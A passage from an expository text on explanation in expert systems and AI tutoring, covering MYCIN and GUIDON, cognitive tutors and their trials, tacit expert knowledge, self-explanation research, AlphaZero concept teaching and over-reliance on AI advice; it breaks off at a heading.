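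A reconstructed explanation may not reflect how the program actually reached its conclusion. Suppose a typing error gives one of MYCIN's rules far too much weight, and the program recommends the right drug only because of the error. The trace would contain the wrong number, but a reconstructed explanation could give excellent medical reasons for the drug without mentioning that number. This would help a physician decide whether to prescribe the drug, but it would not help an engineer find the fault, and the next patient might get the wrong treatment. After-the-fact explanations by language models raise the same difficulty.

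The design is most dangerous when the answer is wrong, because an explainer that starts from the conclusion and looks for support may find some. One protection is to have the explainer solve the problem from its own knowledge and to treat a failure to reach the same answer as a warning. This check is limited by the explainer's knowledge, and it fails if both programs contain the same mistake.

### Writing rules for the learner

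NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and reconstructive explanation all start with an expert's route to the answer, whereas Anderson's group started with the student's. Clancey and Letsinger described their own work early on as roughly the inverse of Anderson's, since they were taking an expert's knowledge apart while Anderson was modelling how a novice puts it together.

This research led to programs called cognitive tutors. Each contains rules that break a skill, such as solving equations, into steps small enough for a student to take one at a time. For 3x + 5 = 20, one rule might be to subtract a number from both sides if it is added to the term containing x. The designers also write rules for common mistakes, such as subtracting 5 from the left side only.

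After each step the student takes, the tutor looks for a rule that would produce it. If the step matches a correct rule, the student carries on. If it matches a mistaken rule, the tutor displays a message written for that mistake. A student who is stuck can ask for hints, which become more specific until the last one states the step. GUIDON had no mistaken rules, and it often had to infer a student's reasoning from a finished answer. A cognitive tutor has much less to infer because it checks each step.

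The tutor also keeps an estimate of whether the student knows each rule. Call the current probability L. A student who knows the rule may still slip, with probability s, and one who doesn't may guess correctly, with probability g. After a correct step, the probability that the student already knew the rule is

L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g].

The tutor then raises L by a fraction t of its remaining distance to 1, to allow for learning during the step. If L starts at 0.5, with s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1, one correct step raises it to 0.84 and a second to 0.96. A mistake on the first step would instead lower it to 0.20. The tutor typically keeps setting problems that use the rule until L passes 0.95, which is called mastery learning.

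This design takes a lot of preparation. Someone has to study how students work, then write rules for what they do, including their mistakes. The subject has to break down into steps a computer can check. The designers write the hints in advance, so a student who asks for a reason they did not anticipate will not get one.

### What happened in schools

Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues evaluated an algebra tutor they had designed, and the course built around it, in three Pittsburgh high schools in 1993–94. Students in the course scored about 15 per cent higher than comparison classes on standardised tests, and about twice as high on tests of the skills the course emphasised.

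A much larger randomised controlled trial by the RAND Corporation, an independent research organisation, found a smaller benefit. According to EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013), the trial began in 2006, took seven years and cost six million dollars. It covered 147 middle and high schools in seven states, and press reports put the number of students at 17,000 or 18,000. Schools were assigned at random, and the trade publication K-12 Dive reports that half of them used Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the commercial course developed from the Carnegie Mellon work.

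In the first year, students in the two groups of schools scored about the same on the final test. In the second year, students in high schools with the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, equates this to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Middle schools showed a similar gain, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because there were fewer students.

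The high school result is solid. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a federal review of the evidence from 5,738 students, found that the trial met its standards without reservations. The cause of the gain is less clear. The schools received a complete course, with a textbook as well as software. The review also describes four days of training for teachers. On the last day, held during the school year, the training staff watched lessons and offered advice. Teachers in these schools reported using more group work. K-12 Dive notes that RAND could not determine whether the software or the overall structure of the course had caused the gain.

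Sales and Pane (2018) found in the software's logs that students often moved on from a section without having mastered it, and worked through units out of order. Both were much more common in the second year, when the benefit was larger. This makes it hard to credit mastery learning for the improvement, though it doesn't show that skipping ahead helps, since teachers had also had a year to get used to the course.

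Other experiments with intelligent tutors in American schools, including tutors of other designs, have found gains of roughly the same size. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, a 2025 analysis that pools such experiments, reports average gains of 0.19 standard deviations in journal articles, 0.14 in conference papers, and a much higher 0.63 in dissertations. Only the journal average was statistically significant.

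### What the tutors' success refutes

Cognitive tutors are built from rules, and students in the RAND high schools learned more algebra with them than without, so rules can teach. Clancey found with GUIDON only that the rules experts had written to reach answers left out much of what a student needed. The algebra tutors are consistent with this finding, because their designers wrote the rules for students and based them on studies of students.

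The trials do count against the stronger belief that students must know why a rule is correct before they can learn to use it. A student can get better at algebra by practising each step and having mistakes corrected at once, and can do well in a test without being able to justify any step. The tutors can therefore pass on performance knowledge, but a higher test score is weaker evidence that students have the support knowledge they would need to recognise when a rule no longer applies.

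RAND compared an entire course with schools' existing algebra courses. To measure how much the missing reasons matter, researchers would need two versions of the same tutor, one that gave the reasons for its rules and one that did not, and a test that included problems where the usual rule fails.

Algebra also suits this approach unusually well, because the designers already knew how to solve every problem in the course when they began writing rules. Someone overseeing a system that solves problems they cannot solve has no list of correct steps to check its work against.

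### A justification as a record of design

By 1993 Clancey had left Stanford and was working with social scientists at the Institute for Research on Learning. Clancey (1993) admits in *Guidon-Manage Revisited* that none of the programs he had worked on, including MYCIN, was in routine use. He had assumed that others would turn well-documented ideas into practical teaching programs, but most computer-based instruction still consisted of pages for students to click through.

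Clancey had also changed his mind about what a justification is. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he had thought of support knowledge as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, an account of why the people who built a model built it that way. He says such an account helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule, and improve it, but does not prove the rule correct.

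On this view, a good rationale describes what was wrong with the previous version when people used it. For example, the rationale for MYCIN's rule about partially treated meningitis is that it makes up for a weakness in the program's other rules, so someone who later improved those rules would know to recheck this one.

A justification can be true without being proof. Tetracycline does bind to growing bone, but the case of the six-year-old showed that this fact is not enough to decide whether to withhold the drug from every future patient.

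Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he was less hopeful about what writing everything down could achieve. NEOMYCIN had a metarule for asking a general question before a specific one. A designer could replace this metarule with the reasons behind it, such as that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. But then the program would need information about how rare the finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry that day, and it might fail to ask the general question in cases where it would have helped. Clancey also stopped believing that a well-organised set of rules would keep terms such as "significant" from changing their meaning, because he had come to think that such changes happen whenever people extend a model.

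His view of teaching changed as well. The MYCIN team had treated knowledge as passing from experts to a program and then to students. He compared the engineers in the middle to priests who write down the word from above. He now thought that students should also learn how a model relates to the medical practice it describes. Given NEOMYCIN's family tree of diseases, they should ask why physicians classify diseases at all, where this classification came from, what it glosses over, and how experts settle disagreements about it.

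Clancey writes that if he had seen things this way in 1975, he would have tried something simpler before building GUIDON. He would have given medical students the original MYCIN and some cases that showed what it could do, then challenged them to defeat it by finding new patients in the clinic whom it got wrong and explaining why it failed. To do this, a student has to work out the assumptions behind the rules. The Bay Area patients who had *Coccidioides* meningitis but had never visited the San Joaquin Valley would have met the challenge.

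Clancey suggested the exercise in hindsight and reported no trial of it. The exercise works only if students can learn the right diagnosis independently of the program. In MYCIN's field they often could, by waiting a day or two for the laboratory to identify the organism.

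## Why human experts leave out steps when they explain

Many other experts have had the same difficulty as the physicians who could not justify MYCIN's rules. In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Researchers now use the term tacit knowledge for what people can use but cannot readily put into words.

Experts leave out steps for at least three reasons. They may have practised a step for so long that they no longer notice it. They may never have put it into words, as with a surgeon who learned by feel how hard to press. Or they may know the step but assume that a beginner doesn't need to hear it. The remedy depends on the cause. Careful questions can sometimes bring back a step the expert has stopped noticing, but they help much less with a skill the expert never put into words. An expert who misjudges what beginners need mostly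 has to watch them make mistakes.

### How practice hides a step

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Ericsson and Simon proposed that people can report only those parts of their thinking that have passed through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results, such as 315 (7 × 45), in short-term memory, and can report them. An adult adding 3 and 4 just remembers that the answer is 7, so there is no intermediate result to report.

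With enough practice, people no longer need to work through a task in several deliberate steps. They recognise the situation and the response comes to mind, much as 7 does when they add 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. A compiled program typically runs about ten times faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. A novice may therefore be able to describe a step that an expert cannot.

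Clancey's objection to the word "compiled" still holds for some omissions, because the expert may never have known the missing steps. Most surgeons once had to think about where to put each finger and have since stopped, but a physician who avoids tetracycline in young children may never have worked through the chemistry.

Several older experiments that Ericsson and Simon review fit their model. In one, people solved a long series of anagrams, all shuffled in the same simple way. They came to rely on the pattern and chose the solution that fitted it when an anagram had two, but they did not report noticing it. They did notice a more complicated shuffle, which they presumably had to work through deliberately. In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, and most said they had used a linking word from an earlier list. A group that practised for ten more rounds after learning the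 pairs reported significantly fewer links.

Asking skilled people for reasons can also change what they do. When clinical psychologists had to explain their judgments of patients' profiles as they made them, they took two or three times as long. They also seem to have weighed the evidence differently, because a statistical model of their judgments in one session predicted their judgments in the next less accurately than it did for colleagues who worked in silence.

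### How much surgeons leave out

Surgical training relies heavily on experts describing procedures completely and accurately, as Clark, Pugh and colleagues point out in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012). Researchers at the University of Southern California measured how complete such descriptions are by filming three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons.

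According to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), the teachers left out an average of 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions, and 3.6 of the 5 decisions, or about 60 per cent of the list. When they mentioned an action, they usually did not explain how to do it, and they gave that detail for only 13 per cent of the actions. Three experts filmed teaching colonoscopy left out about as much, describing 26 to 50 per cent of the "how-to" steps and 25 to 43 per cent of the decisions.

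The interviews used cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step and asks about each action and decision, including what the expert looks for and what would make them act differently. Researchers often combine several experts' answers because each expert tends to forget different things. In such interviews, the three cricothyrotomy teachers described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent once the interviewer began to probe.

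Prompting recovered many of the steps the surgeons had left out, which suggests that they still knew those steps and could describe them. A third of the list was still missing after prompting. The surgeons may have been unable to express some of those steps, but because the list came from other people, it may also include steps they do differently or skip. The study covered only three teachers and one operation, so the exact percentages may not hold generally.

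Lessons based on cognitive task analysis seem to help learners. The review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, which is large for education. Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent over instruction based on current methods of task analysis. But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that in the earlier studies, the lessons built from interviews with experts differed from the experts' own lessons in instructional design as well as content. The studies therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the recovered steps.

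Experts can also be wrong about the steps they do include. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, Feldon (2010) had researchers with varying levels of expertise design simulated experiments and analyse the data. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common among those who did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation. This is a problem for learning from experts, because abstract thinking is probably what students most need explained.

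### Skills that were never in words

Most people who can ride a bicycle never learned a rule for staying upright, so they have none to recall. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that physics can in principle explain the skill completely, but riders cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that no set of if/then rules, however long, could capture some skills. Cheng's example is the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, who carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous stroke.

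This philosophical argument proves less than Cheng wants. Physicists routinely write equations for quantities that all depend on one another, so such relations can be described, though a cook could hardly use the equations while carving. Much of what experts leave out is also far simpler than carving an ox. For example, one sentence can explain why doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children.

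Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, looked for skill without words in the laboratory. In their best-known task, people run a simulated sugar factory and choose the size of the workforce on each turn to keep output at a target. Nobody tells them the formula:

output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

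Output is measured in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the last output was 7,000. Ignoring the random term, 800 workers will produce 16 − 7 = 9, or 9,000 tons. If the manager then keeps the same 800 workers, which seems sensible, the next output will be 16 − 9 = 7, or 2,000 tons below target.

In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, practice made people significantly better at controlling a system but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked aloud as they worked. These results became a standard example of knowledge that people can use but not state.

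A less exciting explanation is that good controllers see less of how the factory behaves. They soon reach 9,000 tons and stay near it, while poor controllers move all over the range. If the questionnaire asks about the whole range, good controllers will do badly on it even if they can easily put everything they have learned into words. Later experiments supported this explanation by finding that better controllers encountered fewer different situations. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) also discusses how hard it is to establish whether knowledge of this task is explicit. The sugar factory task shows that a good performer can fail a reasonable-looking test of understanding, but it is weak evidence that the performer's knowledge cannot be expressed.

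### What experts think beginners find hard

An expert who remembers every step still has to choose which ones to mention. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino studied this choice in 2003 by asking trainee teachers to judge how hard various algebra problems would be for students. For example, the equation 3x + 5 = 20 can also be written as a story problem in which a taxi charges 5 dollars plus 3 dollars a mile, and students must work out how long a 20-dollar trip was. Trainees with more advanced math education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems like this one.

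Beginning algebra students often do better on a story problem than on the equivalent equation, because they can solve the story with arithmetic alone, for example by taking away 5 dollars and dividing what is left by 3. But to someone fluent in algebra, the equation looks simpler, and the story looks like the same equation with extra reading. Nathan and Petrosino called this the expert blind spot.

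The trainees still knew how to solve both problems and could have explained them. They misjudged what students would find difficult, so interviewing them more carefully about their own methods would not have revealed the mistake. The study measured the trainees' beliefs about difficulty but did not follow them into a classroom, where a few weeks of marking homework might have changed their minds.

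### Invented reasons

People's explanations of what they did can be wrong as well as incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people give confident reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly.

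In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

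Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior using general beliefs about what usually causes what, without consulting any memory of their thinking. Experiments on emergencies by Bibb Latané and John Darley support this. People were less likely to help when others were present but insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard the situation described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference, so the participants seemed to know no more about the causes of their behavior than these observers did.

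Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although many of their own predictions about what would influence people also failed. Their studies show that sincere, fluent reasons can be false, but cannot show how often this happens in ordinary life.

In their reply, Ericsson and Simon accept most of the results but attribute them to the questions. In many of the studies, researchers asked people why they had behaved as they did, often well after the event, when guessing a plausible reason was easier than trying to remember. People could not have answered some questions from memory. A shopper who picked the stockings on the right, for example, saw only one arrangement, and the effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers' choices.

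Ericsson and Simon argue that people report their thinking much better when they describe one particular attempt, either while they work or immediately afterwards. In a card-sorting experiment they cite, people stated their rule before placing each card, and the placement contradicted what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret a puzzle that both papers discuss. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for one person to hold both. The experimenter, Norman Maier, would casually set one cord swinging as a hint, and people typically solved the puzzle within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when questioned. Nisbett and Wilson treat this as a failure of self-knowledge. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in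 several steps reported the hint, while those who didn't report it described the solution as arriving in a single step. In their model, a single act of recognition leaves no intermediate steps to report.

Ericsson and Simon's reply is persuasive about the questions, but they had not repeated the disputed experiments with better questions. They say that until someone does, they can only speculate about what people in those situations could have reported.

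The two sides disagree less about experts than about shoppers, because both accept that fast recognition leaves few steps to report. Explaining a skill fully is especially hard in a lecture, because students want a general account, usually with no case at hand, and the expert has automated much of the skill. Working through a real case aloud should give a better account of the deliberate steps, but it won't recover the automatic ones.

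### Inferring the steps from what experts do

If experts cannot say everything they know, someone else might work out the rest by watching them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with a language model and tutors who teach mathematics in first to fifth grade. They used a collection of real tutoring conversations that each ended with a pupil's mistake. For each mistake, the collection included the original novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

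The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. In one version of the prompt, they left the number of steps open, and the model produced eight. In another, they required three steps, to match a framework that earlier researchers had built through cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors. In a third, they asked for the experts' thinking without showing the model any conversations.

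The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is publicly recorded beforehand) with people recruited online who had never tutored mathematics. Each person read three worked examples and either one set of guidance or none, then wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness (whether it helps the pupil find and correct the mistake) and for caring (whether it shows kindness or concern). The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake, after statistical adjustment, so a smaller gap means the novices' scores were closer to the experts'.

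| Guidance the novices read | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from the conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three-step framework | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, from the conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps did better than every other group. They scored 0.52 points higher than the group with the experts' framework, a statistically significant difference, and their scores were not distinguishable from the experts'. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the nine steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations helped much less. But the novices in each group saw the same list, chosen from ten that the model had produced, so some of the difference may come from those particular lists.

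The eight steps' advantage over the experts' framework was mostly in caring, where they reduced the gap by 0.82 points more. The difference in usefulness was not significant. The second step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anyone can do immediately, and about 60 per cent of the replies in the eight-step group opened with something like "Good try".

Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi, but the details fit the expert blind spot at least as well. The experts' framework lists encouraging the pupil among many strategies and motivating the pupil among many intentions. So the experts had put this knowledge into words, but the framework had no guidance for beginners on when to use it.

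GPT-4o both wrote the winning guidance and scored the replies, so it may also have given higher scores to replies that followed its own advice. The researchers had another company's model, xAI's Grok, score the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be identical), and better on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). No pupil saw the novices' replies, so the experiment cannot show whether any child would have learned more.

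In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies using different sets of guidance. General tutoring tips from two university websites produced overall scores about as high as the eight-step approach. The guidance drawn from the conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to teaching mathematics as well as politeness.

The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. GPT-4o compared what experts and novices wrote and described the difference, as a patient human observer might have done. Nobody checked whether the experts actually go through those eight steps, though that may not matter for training novices. Describing someone else's behaviour takes good examples and an eye for patterns. To describe its own processing, GPT-4o would also need some access to that processing, which the experiment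 did not test for.

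## What people gain from explanations: learning a skill and judging an answer

Even a complete and correct explanation can fail to help the person who receives it. A medical student who hears why doctors avoid tetracycline in young children may understand the reason and still not think of it when next treating a child. A physician deciding whether to follow a program's advice has to judge whether the advice is right, and a convincing argument for the wrong drug makes the mistake harder to notice. Education researchers have mostly studied the problem of applying what an explanation teaches, while computer scientists have mostly studied the problem of judging an answer.

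### Why tutors' explanations often teach little

One-to-one tutoring works well, and tutors spend much of it explaining. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) investigated whether the explaining is what helps. They recorded 11 tutors, each taking one eighth-grade student through an 86-sentence passage about blood circulation. In just under two hours, the average tutor made 621 statements, including 327 explanations, while the average student asked 14 questions. For about a third of the sentences, the tutor started explaining as soon as the student turned the page, before the student had shown any difficulty.

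The researchers then looked for features of the conversations that were associated with higher test scores, after allowing for students' reading ability and prior knowledge. Students whose tutors explained more did better on the easier questions, which the passage answered more or less directly. They did no better on the harder questions, which required them to draw their own conclusions, for example about a health problem. Only students' spontaneous comments on their own understanding were associated with better answers to the harder questions. Their replies when a tutor asked something like "Did you understand that?" did not predict how much they had learned.

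These are correlations among 11 students, and a student who notices confusion without prompting may simply be a better student. But other records of tutoring suggest why so much explaining achieves so little. In an earlier line-by-line study of one physics student's tutoring sessions, Chi found that the student showed confusion six times while working on one problem. The tutor ignored it five times and carried on with the planned lesson. Unlike GUIDON, these human tutors knew the steps a student might be missing, but they often did not find out what the student had misunderstood.

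The psychologists Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl reviewed the research on such failures in 2008. They argued that a teacher's explanation needs to fit what the learner already knows, deal with principles, and leave the learner some thinking to do. According to The eLearning Coach, a website for course designers that draws on their work, explanations matter most when a learner meets a new idea or corrects a misconception, and practice matters more later.

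Timing also matters. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, analysed about 125 hours of conversation between expert tutors and physics students. Whatever the tutor explained, students rarely learned anything unless they had reached an impasse, meaning that they were stuck or had realised they were wrong. At an impasse, an explanation sometimes helped, and the kind that helped depended on what they had to learn. Renkl similarly found that students studying worked examples in probability did about half a standard deviation better if they could ask for a further explanation when they wanted one. This may partly explain why cognitive tutors work, since they step in when a student makes a mistake or asks for a hint.

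### Explaining it to oneself

Textbooks, like experts, leave out steps, and readers differ in how many they fill in. In a 1989 study, Chi and other colleagues asked eight college students to talk through worked physics examples, which listed what to do at each stage without saying why. The four students who later did best on the test problems averaged 82 per cent and had produced about 15 explanations of their own for each example. The other four averaged 46 per cent and had produced about three. Chi called this self-explanation, which means working out something the text does not state, such as the reason for a step or how it connects to an earlier one.

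Good students may simply explain more, so *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested whether asking students for explanations would help them understand. Fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system and said what each sentence meant before going on. Ten others read the passage twice.

The explanations often went beyond the text. One sentence says that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and the next says that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. A student concluded that the septum is like a wall that stops the blood from getting mixed up. Neither sentence says this, but readers need to know it to understand why the heart has two sides.

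Students who explained the sentences raised their test scores by 32 percentage points, compared with 22 for those who read the passage twice. On the hardest questions, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. One of these questions asks why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve. To answer it, a student has to work out that the lungs are close to the heart, so the returning blood still has plenty of pressure behind it and is unlikely to flow backwards.

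Some of the benefit may have come from extra time and hints. The researchers had meant the second reading to even out the study time, but the students who explained averaged 2 hours 5 minutes, and the others averaged 1 hour 6 minutes. At 22 points in the passage, the researchers also asked the explainers what a part of the system was for, which directed their attention to something the test would cover.

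In the group that explained, the four students who did so most averaged 87 self-explanations each, and four who did so much less averaged 29. All four frequent explainers ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, and the others did not. The frequent explainers were still often wrong along the way, with an average of only 61 of their 87 explanations correct.

Chi and colleagues thought it hopeless for a textbook to include all these steps. Every part of the heart has a structure, a purpose and a behaviour, each related to those of other parts, and a text that explained every relation would be far too long. Clancey, who met the same difficulty with MYCIN's rules, wanted the tutor to choose which steps to give. Self-explanation leaves that choice to the student, who knows best which sentence did not make sense.

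Supplying the steps may also help students less than having them find the steps themselves. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* compared the two, and in its preliminary results, students who received ready-made explanations learned about as little as students who received none and only paraphrased what they read. An older review by Noreen Webb of 19 studies of small-group work in mathematics and computing also found that students who gave detailed explanations to others tended to achieve more, while receiving them was seldom related to achievement.

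The second part of the 2001 tutoring study tested this more directly. The same 11 tutors came back a week later to teach new students. The researchers asked the tutors not to explain anything or say whether an answer was right, but to use prompts such as "What's going on here?" and "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" If students learned mainly from tutors' explanations, these students should have learned much less. Chi and colleagues found that they learned just as effectively.

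The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also had the passage in front of them and read more of it than the earlier students had, so they still had explanations. Students who read poorly got less out of it. Prompting people to explain works only if they have the material to build an explanation from, and they may put less effort into whatever the prompts leave out. Other teaching methods sometimes work better.

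### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If learners do much of the work themselves, a system might be able to teach them without giving reasons. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this at the highest level of chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, but it doesn't explain why the moves are good.

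The researchers began by looking for ideas inside the network. From a given position, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior ones that its search had also considered. At each step t, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers, z⁺ₜ in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ in the inferior one. The researchers then looked for a vector v that satisfied

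v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that most of them would be zero. Such a vector picks out something that is more strongly present when AlphaZero's plan is going well. They called it a concept, and they used it to find other positions in which the same thing seemed to motivate the best plan.

Most of these concepts were no use for teaching. To choose among them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that usually chose a different move from the finished program in a concept's positions. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, it improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Another filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns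 in games between human grandmasters accounted for them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

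| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows how the moves that follow a choice can take the place of a stated reason. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The extra move is not wasted, because the pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. White comes out ahead because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost if it were not. A grandmaster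 who plays through the moves can see why AlphaZero went to g5 first, but a beginner would see only the loss of the queen.

These players could therefore learn a good deal from AlphaZero's continuations. The researchers also asked them to summarise their thinking at every stage, which is close to a prompt for self-explanation. So the study is evidence that experts can learn from well-chosen examples when the teacher gives no verbal reasons and they supply many of the reasons themselves.

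Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept because they tested only four players. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The players may have learned only to expect a strange answer, which would help with any puzzle in the set, although players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. The final-stage puzzles may also have been easier, though the researchers assigned puzzles to stages at random.

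### Accepting advice because it comes with reasons

In experiments on AI advice, a person sees a case and a system's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and makes the final decision. The explanation might highlight the words or facts that most influenced the system, or give an argument in ordinary English. Researchers hope that people will accept good advice and reject bad advice, and so do better than either they or the system would alone.

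In early studies, people who received recommendations with explanations often made better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this had happened only when the system alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together, so people would have done even better by copying the system. They ran new experiments on three sets of problems, using a system about as accurate as the participants. People with the system's advice did better than either they or the system did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

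A little algebra connects these results. Suppose the system is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h. The person accepts a proportion c of the system's correct answers and a proportion w of its wrong ones, and solves the remaining problems alone. If the person finds all the problems equally hard, the two together are right with probability

ac + h[a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − w)].

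If explanations make people more trusting but no more discerning, so that c and w both rise by d, the probability of a right answer changes by d(a − h). It rises if the system is better than the person, falls if it is worse, and stays the same if they are equally good. The early experiments used a system that was better than the people and found improvement, while Bansal's used one that was equally good and found no added benefit. The formula is only a rough guide because real people and systems often struggle with the same cases.

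The overall score can improve while oversight gets worse. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, a person is right 70 per cent of the time, and explanations raise the person's acceptance of the system's answers by 20 percentage points, whether those answers are right or wrong. The overall score rises by four points, but the person also accepts two more of the ten wrong answers in every hundred.

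Researchers call this over-reliance, which usually means accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that people should not be judged by how things turned out. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a system 99.999 per cent, deferring to the system is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the person has good reason to expect the system to do better. This standard is fairer to the person, but someone who always defers, even for good reasons, catches none of the system's mistakes.

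Explanations can encourage over-reliance in several ways. In some of the experiments that Fok reviews, people trusted a recommendation more because it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good. People who read the explanation before forming their own view tended to stay close to the system's answer. Others may have given the explanation little thought. Some researchers have tried to make people engage, for instance by having the system present evidence for and against several options without recommending one. This can improve decisions, but it takes more time and effort, which users often hoped to save.

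People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. An explanation from an AI system could produce the same false sense of understanding. Asking readers whether they follow it would not reveal the problem, just as asking "Did you understand that?" revealed little in the tutoring sessions. Having overseers write out the argument from memory would be a better test, but it would take much longer and would show only whether they understood the argument, not whether it was correct.

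### What hundreds of experiments add up to

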